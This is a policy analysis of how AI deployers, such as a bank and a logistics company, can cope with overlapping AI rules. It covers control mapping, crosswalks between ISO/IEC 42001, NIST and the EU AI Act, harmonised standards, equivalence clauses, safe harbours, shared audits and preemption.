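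In November, the OCC followed the guidance with its *Super Intelligence* framework (2026), which is for examiners reviewing the generative and agentic systems that the guidance leaves out. The framework uses the term that a recent executive order adopted for AI. It sets out 16 areas for examiners to consider, including testing, privacy and suppliers. It ties scrutiny to the harm a system could do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple program that can start payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

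The OCC says its framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably use it anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) already presents it to clients as a guide to what examiners may consider. The framework does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but one of its illustrations is a board that does, so a cautious bank may well define one too.

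The OCC framework would not cover the imaginary bank, because its supervisor is the Federal Reserve. Such a bank normally has a state charter, so a state agency would oversee it in addition to the five overseers counted earlier. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Two banks using the same AI assistant could therefore face different questions because their charters differ.

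Supervisors are also asking questions that no guidance covers. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun raising AI in routine examinations. By October, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they could control autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). European supervisors were instead pressing banks on their plans for recovering from serious disruption.

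The American guidance is probably no longer the binding regime for the screening model, because it is only advice, whereas Massachusetts can sue and the AI Act will carry fines. The Act does let banks meet some duties through existing financial rules. Examiners can still act on unsafe practices, but they now face a higher bar. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing risks from AI, has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

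### How far banking resembles AI oversight

Inconsistent regulation probably raises costs for AI deployers too, since the mechanism doesn't depend on the product. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues counted only federal agencies and studied only listed companies, while most American AI rules come from states and many deployers are small. If fragmentation hurts small firms more, as the published study suggests, the estimates could understate the burden on a typical deployer. They could also overstate it, because most deployers use AI for only part of their business.

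The contrast between state and federal examiners applies more directly to AI deployers. New York copied much of California's frontier law word for word, and authorities in 27 countries will share enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Since bank examiners disagreed even when they rated the same banks on the same scale, identical wording won't ensure that a deployer gets the same treatment in Dublin as in Hamburg.

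Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. That is reasonable for banks, because supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest ones, receive standardised data every quarter and have decades of experience. Few AI overseers have anything similar. New York City's consumer department, for example, missed most of the possible breaches of the city's hiring law that state auditors later found. Adding a second overseer with so few resources would give a deployer more paperwork but little more scrutiny.

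Bank supervisors eventually learn whether they were too lenient, because bank failures are public. But an AI system that wrongly rejects job applicants can do so for years without anyone outside the company noticing, so a lenient overseer would have no record of failures to answer for.

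## Can one set of controls and records satisfy several standards?

A deployer that answers to several overseers can combine much of the work it does for them, using a method that compliance staff call control mapping. A control is a procedure that an organisation imposes on its own work to reduce a risk or meet a duty, such as requiring a second person to approve each large payment. The deployer writes one set of controls for all the regimes and notes which requirements each control meets.

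### Building a single control

The logistics company could begin with human review, which four of its seven hiring regimes address. It would first split each regime into obligations narrow enough that the company either meets each one or doesn't. Colorado's definition of human review contains at least five such obligations, including the reviewer's training and a ban on defaulting to the tool's output.

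Next, the company groups obligations from different regimes that serve the same purpose, in this case making sure that a competent person decides. It then writes one control for the group, using the strictest version of each element.

| Element | Colorado's Act | California privacy rules | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | The company's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's skills | Trained | Knows how to interpret the output | Competent to change the decision | Competent and trained | Trained to interpret scores, with examples of the tool's known errors |
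| Authority | Can override the output | Can change the result | Can change the decision | Has the necessary authority | Can overrule the score without asking anyone |
| Material | Primary evidence and the main factors behind the output | The output and other relevant information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output | The whole application, the score and its main factors |
| Deference to the tool | Must not default to the output | None stated | Review must be more than a token gesture | Aware of the risk of over-reliance | Writes down a reason for each rejection other than the score |
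| Timing | On request, after a rejection | Before the decision | Before the decision | Throughout the tool's use | Before every rejection |

The California column describes the kind of review that takes a company outside the state's privacy rules on automated decisions. The GDPR column follows the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22. The AI Act column combines the deployer's duty in Article 26 with the provider's duty in Article 14 to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

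Two obligations don't fit the group, so the company has to list them separately. An applicant in Colorado can still ask for reconsideration after a person has read and rejected her application, and the state's August draft would require an independent reviewer where feasible. Under the AI Act, the company must also monitor how the tool operates as a whole and suspend it if its use appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights.

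The company then attaches evidence to the control. A log entry for each application could record who read it, when, which score they saw, what they decided and why. The company could use the same entries to answer questions from Colorado's attorney general and from a German data protection authority. But if reviewers paste the same reason into every entry, the company loses its evidence under all four regimes.

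Software can produce some of these records automatically. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's product, which logs the steps an AI system takes, adds a digital fingerprint that exposes later tampering, and links the log to five articles of the AI Act, including those on record-keeping and human oversight. Such a log can show that a reviewer opened an application and clicked "reject", but not that the reviewer gave it any thought. To check that, the deployer could slip in 40 invented applications in which the tool has misread a licence date, and count how many the reviewers catch.

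Using the strictest value works only when all the regimes set limits in the same direction, but some record-keeping rules set minimum periods while the GDPR limits how long personal data can be kept. If the company kept everything for four years everywhere, it would meet every minimum but breach the GDPR in Germany. One control can still cover record-keeping if it sets the period by place: four years in California, three in Colorado and about six months in Germany.

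A company that writes one control doesn't have to use it everywhere. It can skip human review in New York City and Illinois, where no law requires it.

The last step is to retest the control whenever a regime changes. If Colorado's final rules, due by 1 January 2027, keep the independent reviewer, the company can see from its notes that only the reconsideration procedure needs retesting. Without those notes, somebody would have to reread all seven regimes.

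### Published crosswalks

A company can start from published crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one regime to those of another. NIST offers several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including one that matches it to ISO/IEC 42001. A compliance officer can use them to find clauses on the same subject, but still has to read both texts to see whether they require the same thing.

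Dhiman went further and tried to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act in one scheme. The method was to read the three texts and commentary on them, extract what each contains on roles, risks, controls and evidence, and match the results. Dhiman sorted the shared content into eight domains:

- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data quality
- transparency and records
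- human oversight
- accuracy and security
- monitoring after launch
- suppliers and other third parties

The scheme also compares the three texts on five "layers": their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, which controls they require and what evidence they accept. A company can use the domains to see what it can combine, then check the layers to see where combining may go wrong.

All three texts address each of the eight domains, but a domain such as "data quality" is broad enough that two texts can both cover it while requiring quite different work. Dhiman gives no figure for how many individual requirements match. In a worked example on credit scoring, which no auditor or authority has tested, one set of model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs and a fundamental rights assessment serves an ISO auditor, the company's own managers and the EU authorities.

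In *UGAF-ITS*, Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) measured the overlap between the same three texts for transport systems such as AI-controlled traffic signals. They split the texts into 154 obligations, 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework. They merged these into 12 controls supported by 20 documents, 16 of which serve all three texts. They then used software they had written to compare this approach with handling each text separately. A system spread across vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud needed 20 documents instead of 37, a reduction of 45.9%. For smaller systems, the reduction was between 25% and 50%.

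These figures make the saving look larger than it probably is. Each of the 12 controls contains about 13 obligations on average, and a company still has to meet all of them. A merged document is likely to be longer than each one it replaces, so 46% fewer documents doesn't mean 46% fewer hours. Butt and colleagues also left out about eight of the AI Act's obligations, on procedures such as conformity assessment and CE marking (the label on products that meet EU rules). The other two texts have few equivalents, so including these obligations would have lowered the overlap.

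The software also applied the researchers' own mapping, so it couldn't test whether the mapping was correct. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have yet to test the result. So neither scheme has been tested in a real audit.

In the transport example, a cloud operator's model update may change how roadside signals behave, and the danger may first appear in a car. Three organisations then each hold part of the record. Deployers in other sectors face a similar difficulty. For example, the vendor of the bank's loan-screening model holds the training records.

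### Where a crosswalk misleads

Two requirements can have the same name but cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both require a risk assessment, but much of the ISO assessment concerns risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act's concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the bank's model wrongly rejects 200 Dutch applicants a year, and each loan would have earned €300, the bank loses €60,000, which it would rate as minor. The harm to the applicants, which is what the Act covers, may be serious. A careful crosswalk would link the Act's risk assessment to a separate assessment in the ISO standard, of how an AI system affects individuals and society, because that is a closer match.

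Even a sound match between standards can produce different risk ratings. Credit scoring, for example, stays high-risk under the AI Act even if the bank measures only a modest risk under the NIST framework. Dhiman recommends recording both ratings so that nobody uses the lower one to justify ignoring a legal duty.

Another mistake is to match a requirement on the organisation with a requirement on one AI system. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company's procedures exist and work in general, and may never look at the loan-screening model that has to meet the AI Act's data requirements. A company can also be certified after leaving out some of the standard's listed controls, if it justifies the omissions, so a crosswalk might pair the standard's data controls with the Act's data requirements when the company has excluded those controls.

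The most common error is probably counting partial matches as full ones. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six of the 13 elements that Article 17 of the AI Act requires in a provider's quality management system. It found no counterpart for three of them: a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities. The other three had only loose or optional counterparts. For example, the Act requires the provider to monitor each system after sale, while the ISO standard covers evaluating the organisation's performance.

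Counting partial matches as covered gives 50% coverage of these six elements, while counting only full matches gives zero. BSI sells standards and certification and chose which elements to show, so neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole article. A manager who saw only "50% covered" might assume that half the work was done. A more useful crosswalk would mark each element as fully covered, partially covered or not covered, and describe what is missing from the partial matches.

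### When a standard carries legal weight

A private crosswalk offers no protection if it is wrong, but the EU's harmonised standards include a crosswalk that the European Commission has checked. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. If the Commission accepts the match, it lists the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

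Once the Commission lists a standard, providers that follow it get the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then prove that a provider falls short of the legal requirements. The law firm CMS stresses that the presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions. A standard that the Commission hasn't listed is only good practice guidance.

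The European Commission requested standards in ten areas in May 2023, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, but publication alone gave providers no legal benefit. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the Commission listed the standard on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The other standards were still in development when European Parliament Research updated its timeline a week later.

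The presumption is therefore narrow. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have a proper quality management system. The presumption doesn't extend to whether a particular model is accurate, its training data is suitable or people can oversee it, because the standards on those subjects aren't ready. The Commission also hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's letter-drafting assistant. Providers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but it brings no presumption.

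Deployers gain little directly from EN 18286 because it is for organisations that provide AI systems. The logistics company can't use it to show that its recruiters review applications properly, but it can ask vendors whether they follow the standard, which is more useful than asking whether they hold some kind of certificate. The bank would have more use for EN 18286 if it built its own screening model and so became a provider.

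The first reason an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act is that the European Commission has not listed that standard. European bodies can adopt an ISO standard whole, and the Commission prefers that route when the text fits the law. Here it judged that the ISO standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. BSI's comparison is consistent with that judgment, since the elements of the Act's system with no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern a provider's dealings with public authorities.

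A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its policies, named responsibilities and internal audits for EN 18286, which BSI presents as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. The company still has to add whatever EN 18286 requires that its existing work doesn't cover.

Some people also distrust how these standards are developed. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because authorities must accept the standards as a route to compliance, even though the drafters are mostly experts from standards committees, not legislators.

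### The banks' cybersecurity profile

American financial firms have already tried large-scale control mapping for cybersecurity. In late 2016 their trade associations began comparing the rules, guidance and questionnaires that different supervisors used. More than 300 experts from over 150 institutions worked on the project for about two years. The project produced a list of "diagnostic statements" about a firm's security, which the non-profit Cyber Risk Institute now maintains. A firm assesses itself against each statement and can use the answers with several supervisors.

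According to DTCC, which settles most American securities trades, the first version merged the supervisory texts into 277 statements and mapped them to NIST's cybersecurity framework. The software vendor RegScale says version 2.1 has up to 318 statements covering more than 2,500 requirements. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, puts the 2026 version at 318 statements and more than 3,500 requirements.

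If the last two counted requirements the same way, about 1,000 extra requirements needed no new statements. For AI deployers, that would mean a new regime adds little work once the common list is broad enough. But both firms sell services based on the profile, and they may have defined "requirement" differently.

Smaller firms have fewer statements to answer. The profile sorts firms into four tiers by how much damage a security failure there could do, with the top tier for institutions that global regulators consider most critical, according to the compliance software company Vanta. The number of statements falls from 318 in the top tier to 208 in the lowest, a cut of about 35%. The reduction comes from lower requirements for smaller firms, not from merging duplicates.

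Regulators have accepted the profile, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2021), though its publisher, the American Bankers Association, helped develop the profile. Federal bank regulators retired their own Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in August 2025 (SaltyCloud, *Using the CRI Profile, Complete Guide for Banks and Credit Unions*). When they announced the retirement, they named the profile among the resources that banks might use instead, but declined to endorse any particular one. Examiners can therefore treat a completed profile as a bank's own assessment and still test whether it is accurate. Accepting the profile does not mean that one regulator formally recognizes another's findings.

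There is much less evidence that the profile made banks safer. The ABA Banking Journal described it as intended to reduce the time that firms spend on compliance, and no published study appears to compare breaches, or even hours, at firms that use it and firms that don't. The trade associations developed the profile under the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which told the White House in 2023 that many security chiefs still spent 30% or more of their time on compliance. The figure might have been higher without the profile, but five years of use had not solved the problem. A common questionnaire saves a bank from writing the same answer several times, but it doesn't stop several teams of examiners from visiting.

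In February 2026 the US Treasury released a similar framework for AI in finance. The Cyber Risk Institute, the council and more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It contains 230 control objectives, many tied to specific evidence for auditors and examiners. The number of controls that apply to a bank depends on how far it has adopted AI, which it determines through a questionnaire, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The Treasury also published a glossary because inconsistent terms had caused confusion, as American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reported. Agreed definitions should help prevent people from treating two requirements as equivalent just because they sound alike.

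The two projects have shared origins, but the cybersecurity profile condensed thousands of supervisory provisions into a few hundred statements, while the AI framework mostly expands one voluntary document. It turns the 72 subcategories of NIST's framework into 230 more detailed objectives for banks. The imaginary bank could use the AI framework to prepare for its American examiners, but it would probably still have to do its own mapping for the Dutch applicants and for Massachusetts discrimination law.

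## Can regulators accept each other's approvals?

A deployer can write one control for several regimes, but each overseer still decides whether the evidence is good enough. American banks can give the same cybersecurity profile to several supervisors and still be examined by several teams. These repeated checks end only when one overseer agrees to rely on another's rule, audit or decision. Legislators can arrange this in four main ways.

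| Device | What the firm does | What the overseer accepts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | Complies with another regime that the law or the overseer has approved | Compliance with that regime as compliance with its own | Which regimes qualify, and for how long |
| Framework safe harbour | Follows a framework named in the law, and proves it if accused | The framework as a defence | Whether the firm really followed it |
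| Shared audit | Hires one approved auditor to check several regulators' requirements | The auditor's report in place of some inspections | What each regulator decides after reading it |
| Lead regulator | Deals with the regulator where it has its main office | The lead's investigation and usually its decision | Whether the other regulators object |

### Equivalence clauses in the frontier laws

California's SB 53 contains an equivalence clause for developers of the most powerful models. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its rules on reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent" to California's or stricter, according to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack. The document must also be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

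A developer that wants to use the designated federal standard declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting rule as long as it meets the federal standard, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

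The clause covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and its report on each new model. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate text, has almost the same clause, which saves the developer from writing a second report, but it adds a requirement to send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this "federal reciprocity", and notes that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Suppose Congress required reports within five days. California could accept that as stricter than its own rule. New York would have to decide whether five days is substantially equivalent to three, and could reasonably decide that it isn't. If so, the developer would follow the federal rule for California and the state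 rule for New York.

Illinois could give developers more relief, but its conditions are harder to meet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a federal regime must match the state's rules on incident reports, independent audits, and reducing catastrophic risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the clause the same way. If this reading is right, a federal law that dealt only with incident reports could count toward a developer's compliance in California and New York but not in Illinois.

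No state appears to have designated a federal standard. In September 2026 Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step, and the New York and Illinois laws don't start until January 2027. There is also little to designate, because none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the House of Representatives last summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from advanced developers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

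Because guidance documents can qualify for designation, a state might not need to wait for Congress. Wilson Sonsini describes the Trump administration as preferring voluntary engagement with AI companies. If a federal agency published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents, California could designate it. State law would then require any developer that chose to rely on the guidance to follow it, although no federal official could enforce it.

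The clauses may also protect the state laws themselves. Even if a federal AI law didn't mention state rules, a court might infer that Congress meant to displace them. Morrison Foerster suggests this is less likely if a state already lets developers comply through the federal standard.

### What the EU's AI Act credits

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, accepts compliance with some other EU laws without requiring a regulator to designate them first. Most of these provisions concern banks. A deployer of a high-risk system must monitor how it works, but Article 26 treats a financial institution as having done so if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The institution can also keep the system's logs among the records that financial law already requires.

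Under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, a bank that builds its own AI system, and so becomes a provider, can meet most of the quality management requirements by complying with the governance rules in financial law. It still has to add risk management for the AI system, monitoring after launch and procedures for reporting serious incidents. The national authority that supervises the bank under financial law normally enforces the Act too, so one authority can assess compliance with both sets of rules.

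The imaginary American bank might get no benefit from this. Its main supervisor is the Federal Reserve, and following American guidance does not count toward compliance with the Act. The bank would qualify only if EU governance rules covered its Dutch lending, for example through a subsidiary licensed in the EU.

The credit for monitoring is also generous. Governance rules cover how a bank manages its risks as a whole, through measures such as committees, reporting lines and internal controls. A bank could satisfy them and still fail to notice that its screening model had started rejecting more applicants from one group. The bank gets the credit without anyone having to show that the two sets of rules lead to the same monitoring.

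The Act gives less credit for a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 27, a deployer that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights can build on its GDPR assessment, which already describes the processing, the risks to applicants and the safeguards. The bank would add how long and how often it will use the model, which groups it is likely to affect, who will oversee it and how people can complain. It would then notify the authority that enforces the AI Act, and the data protection authority could still ask for the original assessment, so the bank would have less to write but just as many regulators.

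None of this has had a practical test, because the duties haven't started yet.

### Safe harbours for following a framework

A safe harbour gives a firm some legal protection for following a framework that may have no legal force of its own. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is the best-known American example. A business sued for negligence or another tort over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, as well as federal security rules for firms that must follow them, such as hospitals. The card payment standard counts only in combination with another framework.

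The programme can be simpler for a small business with little sensitive data. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme. The law sets no minimum standard, so a business that ignores it loses only the defence.

The defence has limited value because a business can use it only after a breach and a lawsuit. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a breach that leads to a lawsuit costing $1 million, and the defence would defeat half of such lawsuits. The defence is then worth 0.02 × $1 million × 0.5 = $10,000 a year. If conforming to the framework costs an extra $60,000 a year, the firm needs other reasons to do it, such as having fewer breaches or winning customers who insist on it. The defence would change the decision only for firms whose other benefits already nearly cover the extra cost.

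No published study appears to compare security spending or breaches in Ohio with those in similar states, though this should be possible because Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021 and many states have none. Without such a study, the claim that safe harbours improve security rests mostly on the argument that firms respond to incentives. The incentive could also produce box-ticking, because a firm that expects to prove its conformity in court has a reason to keep good records whether or not its security is good.

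Colorado's 2024 AI act had a narrower defence. To use it, a deployer had to follow NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and also discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, then fix it. This gave firms a reason to look for faults, which a defence based only on documents does not.

The 2026 replacement dropped the defence. A deployer may still get 60 days to fix a violation, without having to follow a framework or find the problem itself. The 2024 act never took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether the defence would have worked. Texas has a similar defence, but its AI law took effect in January 2026, too recently to show much.

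### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program, which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run together, is probably the closest existing model for a shared AI audit. It began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017.

The regulators jointly approve the auditing companies and assess their work, partly by observing audits. A manufacturer hires one of these companies and tells it which of the five countries it sells devices in. The auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices, and against those countries' extra requirements. Two yearly checks follow the full audit, and the cycle starts again in the fourth year.

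Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5 on a common scale, so a serious fault should get the same grade whichever country's rules it breaks. They must warn the regulators of the most serious findings within five working days. Each regulator then decides for itself what to do with the report.

| Country | What the regulator does with the audit |
|---|---|
| United States | Accepts it in place of routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem or before approving some high-risk devices |
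| Canada | Has required it since 2019 for licences to sell all but the lowest-risk devices |
| Brazil | Can use it instead of inspecting the factory itself when certifying makers of higher-risk devices |
| Australia | Takes it into account as evidence about the manufacturer's quality system |
| Japan | Can use it to waive a site inspection or reduce paperwork |

The five regulators share audits of manufacturers, but each decides separately whether to approve a device. An American approval of a heart monitor doesn't let the manufacturer sell it in Brazil. An AI version might have regulators share audits of how a company manages its systems, while each regulator still judged the systems themselves.

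Few manufacturers joined while the programme was voluntary everywhere. Participation grew to thousands of sites after Canada announced that it would accept no other audit. A company that sells only in the United States has little reason to join, because it would exchange occasional, free routine inspections for a yearly audit at its own expense. Joining saves money only for companies that several regulators would otherwise inspect.

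Small manufacturers complained about the expense of Canada's rule, and the regulator shortened the audits for some of them. The pilot's evaluation found the process viable, but there seems to be no published study of whether devices became safer.

A regulator can benefit from recognising private audits even if the auditors are less thorough than its own inspectors. Suppose it oversees 300 firms, 10% of which have a serious fault, and can inspect 100 a year. Its inspectors find 70% of the faults in the firms they visit. Private auditors check 150 firms every year and find 50% of the faults in them.

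| | Inspections of audited firms | Inspections of other firms | Faults found by auditors | Faults found by inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | 50 | 50 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 12.75 |
| Recognition, all inspectors kept | 0 | 100 | 7.5 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Recognition, half the inspections cut | 0 | 50 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 |

Recognition helps the regulator find more faults only if it sends its inspectors to the firms that nobody else checks. If the government uses recognition to cut the budget, the regulator finds fewer faults than before. The calculation assumes that inspectors and auditors miss faults independently of each other. If they tend to miss the same ones, repeat inspections find fewer additional faults, and recognition is more attractive.

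No comparable programme exists for AI. California's planned registry of AI auditors doesn't have to open until January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the state's new audit laws because it feared they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing.

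That fear is reasonable, but the outcome isn't settled. Illinois's audits start in 2028, a year before California's registry has to be ready. California could let auditors with a good record in Illinois register easily, or write rules that make them start again.

### One regulator acting for the rest

The GDPR's "one-stop shop" goes further than a shared audit, because one authority investigates for all the others. If a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the lead authority is the one in the country of its main EU establishment. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The lead authority then issues the final decision.

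Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's authority leads on their cases. Other authorities have often thought its draft decisions too lenient.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, telling users how it uses their data (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
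| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

These cases are not typical, since the Board had issued only nine binding decisions on disputes by the end of 2023, while authorities had closed many more cases without one. But eight of the nine concerned draft decisions by the Irish authority, which was responsible for companies whose users lived mostly elsewhere. Those companies had in effect chosen their lead regulator when they decided where to put their headquarters.

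The right to object let the other authorities correct what they saw as leniency, much as a second bank examiner can catch what the first lets pass. Resolving objections also took time, though less than the investigations did. Ireland opened the WhatsApp case in December 2018 and sent its draft decision to the other authorities two years later. Settling the disagreement and issuing the final decision took about nine more months. The Facebook complaint was filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decision came in January 2023.

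The EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 to speed up these cases. The lead authority will have to send the others a summary of the main issues early on, so that disagreements surface before it has written a full draft. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, though the most complex can be extended by 12 months. The rules apply from April 2027. The WhatsApp investigation, which took about 24 months, would have met the limit only with the extension.

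The one-stop shop helps only companies with an establishment in the EU. If the American bank served Dutch and Belgian applicants from Boston, it would answer to both countries' authorities separately.

The AI Act does not assign a lead authority to a deployer that uses one system in several countries. If one country's authority restricts a dangerous or non-compliant system, it must tell the others and the European Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate steps too. An authority's conclusion that a system is acceptable has no similar effect, so the deployer may have to make its case again in the next country.

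### Which conditions do AI overseers meet?

Recognition is most likely to work when the regimes aim at comparable outcomes. The medical device regulators could share an audit because ISO 13485 already covered most of what each required. The American regulator has since rewritten its quality rules around that standard. Among AI rules, those on incident reporting by frontier developers come closest to meeting that condition, because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

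All three states give credit only for federal standards, so a developer must still file in each state. Extending the credit clauses to other states' laws would be a small change with almost no downside for the public.

Deployers' duties are much less alike. California's privacy agency accepts an impact assessment written for another law if it meets all of California's requirements. Recognition can't safely go much further when the duties differ. The logistics company could not use a New York bias audit to prove to Illinois that its tool doesn't discriminate, because the audit leaves out age, disability and the use of postcodes.

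Overseers trust each other's enforcement even less. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful AI oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement proposed safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and wider incident reporting. If California adopted the wider incident reporting, a federal standard would have to require more to qualify.

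California officials may also struggle to judge another regulator's enforcement while they are still building their own. Singer and colleagues concluded in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate frontier models. Other jurisdictions have little reason to rely on New York City's inspectors, given the city's record on hiring audits.

Regulators share some data, but unevenly. New York's office may pass incident reports to other governmental bodies at its discretion. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as recipients, and that last group may not include agencies in other states. New York could therefore warn California about a dangerous model but might not get a warning in return. Hiring regulators have no shared file, so one that wanted to rely on another's findings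 would often have no record to consult.

AI laws best meet the condition that regulators can withdraw recognition, at least on paper, since California and New York must both cancel a designation that no longer qualifies. However, withdrawal can be hard on firms that relied on the recognition. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which let more than 5,000 American companies receive Europeans' personal data, and the companies got no grace period. The frontier clauses don't provide one either. A cautious developer would therefore keep its state reporting process ready in case a designation ended, and would lose part of the saving that recognition was supposed to bring.

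## Would one binding standard work better than several?

A regulator that accepts another's approvals can later stop accepting them. A legislature can create a firmer arrangement by replacing several rules with one. In a federal country it does this through preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

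### Floors and ceilings

A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The federal health privacy rule is mostly a floor, so a state can give patients more rights than the rule does.

The EU's AI Act generally stops member countries from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, but lets them protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. Germany could therefore pass stricter rules on how the logistics company uses AI to manage its drivers.

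Suppose Congress passed a law requiring employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants about the tool, explain a rejection within 45 days to anyone who asks, and keep records for two years. The table shows what would change for the logistics company, assuming a ceiling displaced every state and city rule written for hiring tools.

| Duty | State or city law from January 2027 | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
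|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a rejection in Chicago | None | On request, within 45 days | On request, within 45 days |
| Explaining a rejection in Denver | Within 30 days, without a request | Within 30 days, without a request | On request, within 45 days |
| Human review in Denver | On request, where commercially reasonable | On request, where commercially reasonable | None |
| Bias audit in New York City | Every year | Every year | None |
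| Records in California | Four years | Four years | Two years |
| American regimes for the tool | Five | Six | One |

Applicants in Chicago gain the same right under either version, but those in Denver and New York keep their present protections only under the floor. The floor gives the company another set of rules to follow, and it saves work only if states then repeal their own rules or accept federal compliance instead. The ceiling saves much more work, but only in the United States, which accounts for 15 of the company's 26 duties.

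### What Washington has tried

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The moratorium would have put almost no federal rules in place of the state laws. If it had passed, the logistics company would probably have had few of its American duties on hiring tools until 2035. The vote shows little about how senators would vote on a moratorium paired with a serious federal standard.

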